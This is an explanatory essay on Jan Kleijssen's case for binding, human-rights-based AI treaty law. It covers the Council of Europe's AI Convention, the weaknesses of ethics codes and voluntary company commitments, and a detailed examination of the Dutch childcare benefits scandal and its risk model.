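# Jan Kleijssen's case for binding AI law based on human rights

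## Who Jan Kleijssen is and what he has called for since 2018

Jan Kleijssen is a Dutch lawyer who worked for 40 years at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, and helped to start its work on a treaty about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that voluntary ethics codes cannot protect people from harmful uses of AI, and that states need enforceable treaty law built on human rights. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted its treaty, a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention). By then Kleijssen had been calling for binding rules for more than five years, and his demands had changed, partly because his own position had changed.

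### The Council of Europe and its instruments

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law after the Second World War. It has had 46 members since it expelled Russia in 2022. People often confuse it with the European Union, which is a separate body with 27 members. Every EU country belongs to the Council of Europe, and so do non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine.

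The two organisations also make law differently. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in its member states, such as the AI Act. Kleijssen (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a lecture at Leiden University, described the Act as a product safety regulation that sets conditions AI systems must meet before companies can put them on the European market. The Council of Europe cannot pass such laws. It drafts treaties, called conventions, which bind a state only after the state has signed and then ratified them, meaning it has formally agreed to be bound. But states outside Europe can join many of these conventions. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has seventy parties from all continents, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), the abstract of a talk Kleijssen gave at a Swiss security conference.

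Kleijssen's argument turns on the differences between three kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics code | A company, a profession or a public body, alone or with others | Nobody in law; those who adopt it promise to follow it | No court |
| Soft law | States acting together, for example in a recommendation or a set of guidelines | No state in law, unless the state writes the rules into its own law | National courts, but only where national law has taken the rules over |
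| Convention | States, by negotiation | The states that ratify it | It varies: national courts, a monitoring committee or, for the European Convention on Human Rights, an international court |

The distinctions are less sharp in practice than the table suggests. In *Justice and beyond*, a 2021 interview with Justice Trends, Kleijssen gave the example of the European Prison Rules, which are soft law because they are not a treaty. Many member states have nonetheless made them binding domestically.

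The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 lets individuals bring a state before the European Court of Human Rights, judicial supervision that Kleijssen called "unique" in the Leiden lecture. Most of the Council of Europe's some two hundred conventions don't give individuals access to a court in Strasbourg. Convention 108, the data protection treaty of 1981, has a consultative committee instead. The "binding" law Kleijssen asks for would therefore place obligations on states, but what an individual could obtain would depend on the particular treaty and the national law that carries it out.

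### From official to advocate

Kleijssen, born in Almelo in 1958, studied international law in Utrecht and international affairs in Ottawa. He began his career in Strasbourg in 1983 as a lawyer at the European Commission of Human Rights, the Council of Europe body that then screened complaints before they could reach the Court. According to *Director Jan Kleijssen* (Council of Europe), he then worked for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, headed the Secretary General's private office until 2004, and in 2011 became director for the information society and action against crime. He led some 200 staff working on subjects from cybercrime and data protection to prisons, and later on AI. He retired in February 2023, and that month ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation that campaigns for responsible AI, announced that he had joined its advisory board.

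ALLAI called him "the driving force behind the AI-treaty" when presenting him as a new adviser. It had reason to be generous, but other evidence supports the description. Kleijssen said in Leiden that he had "pushed hard" for the Council to take up AI, and his directorate supplied the secretariat of the first committee that worked on it. As an official, he could prepare, propose and persuade, but the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, made the decisions.

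After he retired, he and ALLAI's founder, Catelijne Muller, represented the organisation in the treaty talks as observers, who could attend but not vote. They had been in contact since at least 2019, when Muller thanked him for the invitation in her speech at the first committee's opening meeting, as ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller opens first meeting of CAHAI at the Council of Europe* records. He made most of his statements up to February 2023 as a civil servant answerable to 47 governments (later 46), and the later ones as an advocate.

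### What he asked for, stage by stage

There is little evidence of what Kleijssen called for in 2018. In May, after a ministerial session in Elsinore, Denmark, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe appointed him to lead the work on proposals for the organisation's future. The official list of his speeches and articles, the Council of Europe's *Jan Kleijssen Director*, has no entry for 2018, and its first speech with AI in the title dates from February 2019. A longer curriculum vitae, Leiden University's *Jan Kleijssen*, lists two interviews from 2018, neither with AI in its title. One is "Mensenrechtenmens" (roughly, "human rights person"), in the Dutch human rights journal *NJCM-Bulletin*, and the other is a news interview about gifts to members of parliament and their second jobs.

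Kleijssen may have written *How to regulate the development of artificial intelligence?*, an undated statement on the Council's AI website, as early as 2018. In it, he wrote that the Secretary General "will propose" a strategic agenda to the ministers as part of the Elsinore reform. The ministers took up the reform proposals in Helsinki in May 2019, so he probably wrote the statement in the preceding twelve months. He asked for regulation that leaves essential decisions to humans, and for "clear limits" on machine learning, the technique by which computers derive their rules from data. Beyond those limits, he wrote, the risks of discrimination, loss of privacy or manipulation of opinion would be unacceptable. He noted that industry wanted closer links with institutions, but added that "we need to go even further, quickly".

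The only concrete step he announced was that AI regulation would be on the organisation's agenda as a major challenge "by 2028", which was much more modest than that language. Kleijssen did not explicitly ask for an AI treaty, but the precedent he chose was one: the 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, which was followed in 1998 by a protocol banning human cloning.

Kleijssen's first firmly dated demand is from January 2019, in an article published in French with a note that the opinions were his alone. He wrote that public authorities and the digital industry were treating the dangers of AI purely as a matter of ethics, and so avoiding serious thought about binding rules with sanctions. He called a legal framework urgent and wanted it to secure "red lines", uses of AI that the law forbids outright.

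He proposed that no algorithm should interfere in a doctor's decision at the end of a patient's life, and that no statistical estimate of reoffending should steer a criminal court towards depriving someone of liberty. He also argued that robots and self-driving vehicles should probably not become legal persons, since the people who build and run them might then escape responsibility. He called for "human rights by design", meaning that developers build safeguards into a system from the start, and for a new regulated profession with both technical and legal training to make sure they do. Most of these proposals are more detailed than anything he asked for later. He was vague about the form of the law, writing of a legal framework and principles without saying whether that meant a new convention.

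A month later he struck a different tone when he closed a conference in Helsinki. In his speech to the Council of Europe's *High-level Conference "Governing the Game Changer"* (2019), he said the organisation would look for gaps in existing law, continue with recommendations and other non-legislative measures, and "explore the feasibility of a legal instrument" setting a general framework for AI. He said that oversight bodies need strong mandates and the capacity to enforce. But he presented the question of whether ethical frameworks were enough as one the conference had discussed, and he credited the call for binding rules to David Kaye, a United Nations rapporteur, and to industry representatives. He probably had not changed his mind within weeks. He was now speaking for the organisation, and its ministers had not yet decided anything.

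On 17 May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, also meeting in Helsinki, used much the same cautious words when it gave instructions to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI. On 11 September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do this by 31 December 2021. The terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), gave each member state one vote. The EU, observer states such as the United States and Japan, partner companies and civil society groups could attend but not vote.

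CAHAI first met from 18 to 20 November 2019. The following week, Kleijssen chaired the session *Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019) in Berlin at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. Before CAHAI, he explained, the Council had worked sector by sector, with separate guidelines on AI in areas such as data protection and culture. According to the session transcript, he called CAHAI "the first international effort to go beyond the ethical frameworks that exist" and counted about 200 such frameworks. He said its aim was a legal framework with rights and obligations.

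Kleijssen told the session that 47 governments had decided to start working on a legal framework. This went slightly beyond the mandate, because the governments had so far agreed only to find out whether a framework was feasible. The speaker at the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee* had been more careful, and asked members to work out what a binding framework might look like "if we choose to follow that path".

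CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* reported that states could make binding law by amending existing treaties or by adopting a new instrument. Amendments could include, for instance, a protocol on AI to the European Convention on Human Rights or an update of the cybercrime and data protection treaties. In his *Justice Trends* interview in June 2021, Kleijssen spoke of "a basic treaty on AI – possibly a Convention", with clear rules for every stage from design through development to application. This is the first of his dated statements to name a treaty as the goal. He hoped to see one on the table within two and a half years, so around the end of 2023. He made that forecast before negotiations had begun, and he missed by about five months.

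CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a list of possible elements for a legal framework. The magazine Tech For Good summarised the plan as Kleijssen and the committee then saw it in *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, an interview from March 2022. The treaty would lay down basic principles and leave out detailed technical parameters. It would apply to public and private actors, and states outside the Council could join.

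A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), conducted the negotiations under a mandate that began on 1 January 2022. Its task went further than CAHAI's because it was to negotiate a legal framework that could include a binding instrument. The ministers also required the framework to be "conducive to innovation", a condition absent from CAHAI's terms. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* dates CAI's first meeting to April 2022 and its tenth, at which it finalised the text, to March 2024. The committee continued until the end of 2025, when a steering committee for new digital technologies succeeded it, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

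Kleijssen gave the Hans Franken Lecture in Leiden on 30 June 2023, in the middle of these talks and four months after his retirement. He wanted governments to give "top priority" to regulating AI through internationally binding standards. The negotiations were confidential, but there was already a public dispute over whether the treaty should cover the private sector or only the use of AI by public authorities. Kleijssen wanted it to cover both, and considered it "essential" that governments uphold the treaty's minimum safeguards "for all uses of AI". The idea already appears in the 2022 interview, but then it had looked like an agreed part of the plan. By the time of the lecture it was in doubt, and he was no longer an official who had to leave the argument to governments.

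Earlier in 2023, prominent researchers and executives had signed open letters warning of catastrophe from future AI, one of which proposed a six-month pause in developing powerful models. Kleijssen called the appeals for a pause disingenuous and thought a pause would mainly help the companies already in the lead. He wanted those companies to deal with existing risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had mentioned the need to start negotiating an international treaty, and Kleijssen responded that European policymakers had started years before.

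His latest known contribution is his talk at Swiss Cyber Storm in 2025. The abstract is mostly a history of the Council of Europe's technology treaties and contains no new demand. It credits the Council with "setting binding legal standards on a global level". That was premature for AI, because a convention binds only those who ratify it. A later Council leaflet on the AI Convention lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Kleijssen appears to have made no public statement on the treaty in 2026.

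## Why he holds that ethics codes are not enough

Kleijssen made his fullest case against relying on ethics codes in his January 2019 article in L'Observateur de Bruxelles, a French-language law review. He wrote that most major powers see AI as a source of strategic influence and economic growth. He argued that governments therefore share the digital industry's interest in avoiding regulation that might slow research and investment, which is why both prefer to rely on ethics.

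That claim is about motives. A code adopted for a poor motive might still work, so he also needed an argument about the codes themselves.

### From many codes to red lines

Kleijssen started from the number of codes. He listed ten from 2017 and 2018, including Google's and Microsoft's principles and the Montréal Declaration, and said that their common approach was to ask developers and users to regulate themselves. He granted that this could look satisfactory while the technology was changing so fast. But he said the codes varied so much that the rules had become fragmented and hard to rank, though he didn't go as far as saying that they contradicted one another. He complained that readers could hardly tell which principles reflected a general consensus and which might protect only the interests of their drafters.

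Kleijssen defined ethics as a guide to individual behaviour that helps a person facing conflicting values decide alone. A legal rule, by contrast, binds everyone in the name of the general interest and draws its legitimacy from the vote of elected representatives. He accepted that ethics often precedes law, but he thought that it could not effectively protect the most important interests and that only a legal framework could enforce red lines.

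Kleijssen took some of his possible red lines from an expert group advising the European Commission, which had singled out the scoring of citizens without their consent, AI systems that do not identify themselves as such, and autonomous weapons. He added end-of-life medical decisions and criminal sentencing because a doctor or judge may follow a computer's recommendation to avoid taking responsibility for a different decision, even if the system is only supposed to assist them. A code that appeals to professionals' own judgement is weak protection here, because the system puts pressure on that judgement.

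Near the end of the article, he noted that privacy law often relies on individuals to opt in or out of the use of their data. In mass processing, one person's withdrawal changes almost nothing unless a very large number of others withdraw at the same time. He wanted rules against intrusions that are minor for each person but add up to major harm to society. This objection applies to some existing binding law as much as to ethics codes. He also feared that people would come to trust algorithms so much that systems understood only by their developers would gradually replace the rules that parliaments make.

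Two parts of the argument are weaker than they look. His definition of ethics fits moral philosophy better than it fits most AI codes, which organisations write for their own staff, for public bodies or for whole industries. His point about elected lawmakers supports national legislation more directly than it supports a treaty, because government officials negotiate treaties and a national parliament that votes on ratification can usually only accept or reject the text.

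### How far the codes agree

Within months, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tested the claim about fragmentation by collecting 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Of the 84, 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice and fairness, 60 the avoidance of harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. Although no principle appeared in every document, a reader could identify a common core, so Kleijssen's complaint about fragmentation was soon out of date.

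But the documents agreed mostly on the names of principles. Those that called for transparency differed over what to disclose, such as source code, the use of data or a system's limitations. Few defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry. Two consultants to CAHAI, the Council of Europe's first AI committee, later reviewed 116 documents and found much the same. According to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2021), which CAHAI adopted in December 2020, the codes agreed on generic principles but tended to disagree sharply over what to do in practice.

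His suspicion about the drafters' interests also has some support. Companies had issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18, so industry did not dominate. But Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents referred to discrimination much less than to fairness or bias. On transparency, companies mostly proposed technical solutions, while calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations. Companies that preferred duties they could carry out themselves would be expected to write this way, but the pattern could also just reflect how engineers think.

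One of the 84 documents was the Council of Europe's own ethical charter on AI in the courts, adopted in December 2018. In his article, Kleijssen listed it among the organisation's work on AI, so he evidently saw some value in such texts.

### A refused benefit, under a code and under law

In his 2022 interview with Tech For Good, Kleijssen emphasized accountability more. If two people have a dispute, he said, "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard". Such a standard also places no obligation on governments. He had in mind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities using an automated system wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

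Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's software marks her application as probable fraud, partly because of her address, and the agency turns her down. The agency has promised fairness, transparency and human oversight in its ethics code.

If she has only the code to rely on, she may never learn that software played a part. If she finds out and asks for the reasons, an official can reply that the system is confidential. She can complain that the agency has broken its own principles, but the agency decides whether she is right. Even if it agrees, the code gives her no claim to the money. She can still use whatever ordinary appeal national law offers, but the code doesn't strengthen it.

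Now suppose that national law contains the rights CAHAI proposed in the Council of Europe's study. The agency must tell her promptly that an AI system informed the decision, and explain what kind of data the system uses and how the system affects her. She can demand that a person review the refusal. If she sues, she can obtain relevant information from the agency or its supplier, including training and testing data if they matter to the case. The usual rules on sharing the burden of proof in discrimination cases apply, so the agency may have to show that it did not discriminate. If she wins, the court can order the agency to stop the unlawful practice and repair the damage.

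The comparison favors law because it assumes that parliament has passed all these rules, that she can afford to sue and that the judge will question the software. In the Dutch case, according to Tech For Good, courts at first rejected the families' claims because they assumed that an automated system could not make mistakes. A treaty would not be enough by itself because, as CAHAI noted, people usually cannot invoke a framework convention directly until their state has passed legislation. The example therefore supports binding national law, and supports a treaty only to the extent that it leads states to pass such law.

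### Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Kleijssen objected mainly on principle and offered no figures on how often organisations follow their codes. Researchers have since produced some, but these figures cover AI developers' promises about safety and security, which are usually more specific than the codes of 2018.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that leading AI companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

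Scores varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues thought market forces clearly encouraged. But 11 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing it. That is quite plausible for security, where publishing details could help an attacker. But secrecy matters almost as much to Kleijssen's argument as a breach would, because the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor compliance and outsiders could not tell whether a silent company had kept its promise.

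Later commitments have had similar problems. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. The frameworks' wording is more revealing than their scores, since many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment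 to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies can revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one lowers its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

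Still, the frameworks have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off their early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. Companies also keep making promises. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited public comment, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Yet Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to pause development unilaterally. It explained its reasons at length, but nobody outside the company could have held it to the promise.

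All this fits Kleijssen's view that voluntary rules leave too much to those who adopt them, but it doesn't show that the same companies would obey a treaty. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that there was still little evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory AI rules work.

### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law, a term they also use for companies' own codes, can accept much of this and still think Kleijssen has the wrong priorities. In Carnegie Council's recorded discussion *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that soft law suits AI because people can adopt it quickly and revise it as they go, though he did not present it as a complete solution. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected only sporadic and piecemeal regulation for some years, with soft law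 mostly filling the gap.

The treaty's history supports Kleijssen's point about speed. More than five years passed between his article and the adoption of the AI Convention, and two more before the European Union ratified it. But he told Justice Trends that the Council of Europe had once negotiated a binding protocol on foreign terrorist fighters in seven weeks. Governments can move that quickly when they already agree on the aim, but they did not agree on AI. CAHAI also warned that no one can oblige a state to ratify a convention, even one it has voted for.

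Soft law can also reach more countries. BIICL's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* reports that by 2025 more than 80 had policies or initiatives in line with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The Federation of American Scientists says soft law can let everyone involved help write the rules. But a policy in line with a principle may change little for the people it is meant to protect.

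Soft law's own advocates supply the most awkward figure for their case. Brookings' *How Soft Law Is Used in AI Governance* describes Arizona State University researchers' database of 634 soft law programmes on AI, published between 2001 and 2019. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that about two-thirds of them had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The programmes that worked better tended to have credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. So both sides think enforcement matters, but they disagree over whether it has to come from the state.

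Kleijssen never proposed abandoning ethics codes. He called ethical frameworks "useful" in the Tech For Good interview and said his organisation took inspiration from them when deciding what the law should regulate.

Outside the Council of Europe, a California law, SB-53, has since given legal force to AI companies' voluntary promises. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. What counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law makes promises enforceable, but it may also encourage companies to promise less.

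### The fear that regulation slows innovation

Kleijssen told Tech For Good that justice ministries leaned towards common rules, while several economics ministries at first feared that rules would hold Europe back in the race with the United States and China. The magazine's own reply is that medicine and finance have flourished in Europe under very tight regulation, and that the medical industry developed one of the main COVID-19 vaccines in record time.

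The example of medicine shows that strict rules and innovation can coexist, but not how many products companies abandoned because of the rules, or whether AI is similar enough to medicine for the comparison to hold. Kleijssen had gone further in L'Observateur de Bruxelles, claiming that companies that built in a high level of protection would gain a competitive advantage. If that were generally true, companies would have good reason to do so without a law, but their record on voluntary commitments suggests that the incentive is often too weak.

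CAHAI took the objection more seriously, warning in the Council of Europe's study that overly rigid rules in a widely accepted convention could stifle research, including work that might save lives. It also argued that uncertainty about which rules apply deters developers. It proposed either keeping a convention's obligations from becoming too detailed or adopting a framework convention of broad principles and adding specific protocols later.

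### What a new treaty would add to existing law

The hardest question for Kleijssen is what people in Europe would gain from more binding law, since they already have some alongside the ethics codes. He conceded to Justice Trends in 2021 that the European Convention on Human Rights already partly covers many of the concerns about AI, and that it applies to machines too. If so, he cannot make his case simply by comparing codes with binding law.

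CAHAI accepted the premise, writing that there was "no legal vacuum", but it found several gaps. Existing rights are broad, and it is often unclear what they require of someone who builds or uses an AI system. The right to a fair trial, for example, could include a specific right to examine and challenge evidence that an AI system has produced. Lawmakers could also use the ban on discrimination as the basis for a duty to check a system for unjust bias throughout its life.

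Existing law also failed to guarantee some of the conditions people need to use their rights, such as human oversight, technical robustness and an explanation of important decisions. This is probably CAHAI's best answer. The woman refused housing benefit already has a right not to be discriminated against, but she can do little with it if she cannot find out that software scored her application or what it took into account. Data protection law helps only where personal data are involved, and the Council's own modernised data protection treaty, which adds a right to know the reasoning behind automated processing, had not yet entered into force.

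A third gap concerns harm to society as a whole, which Kleijssen had raised in 2019. People whose own rights have been violated can go to court, but it is much harder to bring a case about damage to an election or to democratic institutions. CAHAI therefore wanted public oversight and clear duties for those who develop and use AI systems. It added that differences between national rules left cross-border harms poorly covered.

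Relying on judges to fill these gaps means waiting for people to suffer harm, recognise it and bring the right case. CAHAI thought it quite possible that the European Court of Human Rights would read some of the new rights into the existing Convention. But in December 2020 the Court had no case law specifically on AI, and CAHAI knew of no relevant case pending. States could have added a protocol to the Convention instead, but CAHAI considered a protocol unsuitable for detailed requirements and worried that it would burden an already overloaded court.

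CAHAI was not neutral, since Kleijssen's own directorate ran its secretariat. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a guide to CAHAI's study for general readers, stated the study's conclusion more bluntly than CAHAI had: "A new legal framework is needed." But Kleijssen said that the member states, which would have to accept the obligations, had approved the study unanimously.

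CAHAI recommended combining binding and non-binding instruments, with general principles in a convention and more detailed rules for particular sectors. It mainly criticized existing human rights law for being too general to guide developers and public authorities on AI. Yet it was prepared to make the new treaty general as well, to win over reluctant states and avoid stifling research. This difficulty also affects Kleijssen's case.

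## The harms he argues from: discrimination, surveillance and damage to democracy

Kleijssen argues mostly from harm people have already suffered. His main example is the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, his own country, in which the state ruined thousands of families over small or imaginary errors. But AI probably didn't cause most of the damage, and the Netherlands probably already had the law to prevent it.

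### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch state paid part of parents' childcare costs, depending on their income. It paid in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and the tax authority often checked the details only years later. Parents had to pay the rest of the bill and be able to prove they had done so. The fullest account in English is the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers. It explains that parents who could not prove they had paid their full contribution had to repay the allowance for the whole year, even if they had acted in good faith.

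Under this "all or nothing" approach, a mother who received €10,000 towards a bill of €12,000, and could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, would have to repay the full €10,000 rather than a few hundred euros. Some families had received about €30,000 a year, and demands could go back five years, so Kleijssen's account to Tech For Good of a single mother who had to repay €100,000 is plausible.

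In 2013 the public learned that a criminal group had recruited people to register in the Netherlands, claim benefits and leave. Under political pressure, the tax authority became much stricter. A new anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the recipients it looked at were "bad". In its best-known case it investigated a childminding agency and unlawfully stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents, but found no fraud.

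The authority also began using a risk model in April 2013. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes how it worked. Staff gave the model thousands of childcare and housing benefit applications that case handlers had already found correct or incorrect. The model identified the features that best separated the two groups, such as income, benefit debts or the distance between home and nursery. Each month, before payment, it scored every application from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Case handlers then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

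One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. The authority dropped this feature from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019, because it no longer predicted errors well. By the ministry's own account, the childcare applications with the highest scores came disproportionately from people without Dutch citizenship, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000.

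Kleijssen told Tech For Good that there had been "no human oversight". In fact, the model only chose which applications to check, and case handlers decided what to do with them. But the handlers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so they could not tell that the model was biased. The ministry admitted that nobody had thought enough about the model's purpose and overall results.

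Many parents appealed, and some won in the lower courts. The tax authority then took those cases to the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, which upheld the all-or-nothing approach. Until 23 October 2019, the Council refused to consider whether a repayment was out of proportion to the error. According to the Venice Commission, the judges' mistake was to read the benefits law too strictly. Tech For Good's explanation, that courts assumed an automated system could not make mistakes, does not fit the court record.

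The government apologised and resigned in January 2021, and parliament asked the Venice Commission what had gone wrong. In October 2021 the Commission criticised all three branches of the state. Parliament had deliberately passed a harsh law, despite a warning that it needed a hardship clause. The tax authority had gone against its own legal advice by choosing the strictest reading of that law, and the courts had let it do so. On AI, the Commission wrote that "discriminatory practices were systematised through algorithms", and it suggested keeping anonymised training data so that others could look for bias later. It concluded that the Dutch system had eventually corrected itself, though far too late.

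In his Leiden lecture, Kleijssen cited the opinion's finding on algorithms but left out its much longer criticism of the benefits law.

### His figures

The 2022 interview refers to over 20,000 families whom the system flagged for fraud and more than 1,000 children taken into care. In the 2023 lecture, Kleijssen said that up to 35,000 people were accused, 94% of them without justification, and put the number of children at about 3,000.

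Kleijssen's second set of figures for the accusations comes from the Dutch parliamentary inquiry of 2020, which the Venice Commission quotes. Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as acting in bad faith or with gross negligence. In 94% of cases the label was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reason or had not told the parents the reason. Kleijssen was wrong to present the 94% as the result of a biased algorithm, because it is an error rate for labels applied by officials.

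Kleijssen's figures for children taken from the homes of childcare benefit scandal victims rose because the official figures did. Statistics Netherlands first counted over 1,100, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ministers ‘shocked’ by latest childcare benefit scandal revelations* (2021). Its count since 2015 had reached 2,090 by November 2022, according to NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022). The justice ministry counts 3,058, possibly because it used data going back to 2005.

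Kleijssen went further in 2022, saying that the children were taken away because the state considered their parents fraudsters. Statistics Netherlands tested this by comparing 4,100 victim families with non-victim families of similar background and income. A summary by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), *Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2022), reports that the victims faced child protection measures about four times as often as most families receiving the allowance, but no more often than the similar families. The inspectorate first said this showed that the scandal had not raised the risk. In January 2023 it corrected itself and said only that there was no evidence of an increase on average.

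An average can hide individual tragedies. A committee spoke to 35 children and 61 parents and concluded that none of these children would have gone into care if the state had dealt with the effects of the accusations earlier, according to DutchNews.nl's *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025). The families had volunteered, so they may not be typical. Some parents very probably lost their children because of the scandal, but nobody knows how many. The figure of 3,000 includes all victims' children who went into care, whatever the reason.

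### How much harm the algorithm did

The benefits agency published its own study of the model, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), in December 2024. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and about 26,000 of the applications were for childcare. Only about 5,500 of these people were recognised victims of the scandal. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported 33,335 recognised victims in January 2024, so the model had selected roughly one in six of them.

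The number of victims is disputed. The state eventually compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The finance ministry replied that it could not tell without reassessing every file. If the insiders are right, and all 5,500 people the model selected were victims, it selected nearly a quarter or more of all victims but still missed most of them.

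The agency also compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons, and found no sign that officials treated the first group more harshly. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for documents, 71 of 221 in the model's group got a reminder, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Two professors reviewed the work, but the agency was investigating itself, and the comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable. The study also did not test whether the model had picked the right people.

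According to the inspectorate's summary, parents of Turkish origin were nine times as likely to become victims as parents of Dutch origin, and parents of Moroccan origin more than six times as likely, after allowing for about thirty other characteristics. The model's citizenship feature cannot explain all of this, because it treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, including the many parents of Turkish or Moroccan origin who also had a second nationality. Other features may have stood in for origin, but much of the discrimination probably came from officials.

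The benefit rules caused most of the financial damage. Under a milder law, parents whom the model selected would have had to correct an error and repay a modest sum. Without the model, officials would still have chosen people to check by other means, and under the same law the repayments would have been just as ruinous. The Venice Commission thought it arguable that the law's rigidity was the root cause, and it pointed to a similar affair in Norway. For years, officials there misapplied the rules on taking benefits abroad, and some people went to prison for fraud they had not committed. The Commission mentions no algorithm in the Norwegian case.

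### Missing law or law that nobody applied

The Netherlands already had binding law against much of what happened. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, in force there, forbade public authorities to discriminate. Data protection law applied too. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine. The tax authority also had to assess the model's privacy risks in writing, but completed that assessment only in March 2021, eight months after abandoning the model for good.

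So the authorities had law they could apply, but applied it years late. A deputy ombudsman had already questioned the citizenship feature in 2013. The European Convention could also have protected parents from the repayments, because Dutch courts must set aside national law that conflicts with it. But the Council of State, which would also have ruled on claims under a new treaty, held that the relevant rights did not cover an allowance paid in advance.

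Kleijssen can still draw some support from the case. The regulator that condemned the model was enforcing binding law, and it could not have enforced an ethics code. Existing law also had a gap, because the EU's data protection rules restrict decisions based *exclusively* on automated processing, and here a person always made the final decision. The Venice Commission considered the restriction relevant anyway, but a lawyer for the tax authority could have argued otherwise. A clear duty to test such a model for bias, and to tell people that it had selected them, would have closed that gap, though it would not have softened the all-or-nothing approach.

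### Amazon, bail and exam grades

His other discrimination cases are real, but he described at least one inaccurately. In 2021 he told Justice Trends that Amazon's recruitment software had learned from a staff with no women in senior positions and had automatically excluded all women from senior jobs. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, described an experimental tool that had learned from ten years of mostly male job applications and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The tool was biased, but there is no evidence that it excluded every woman or lost any particular woman a job.

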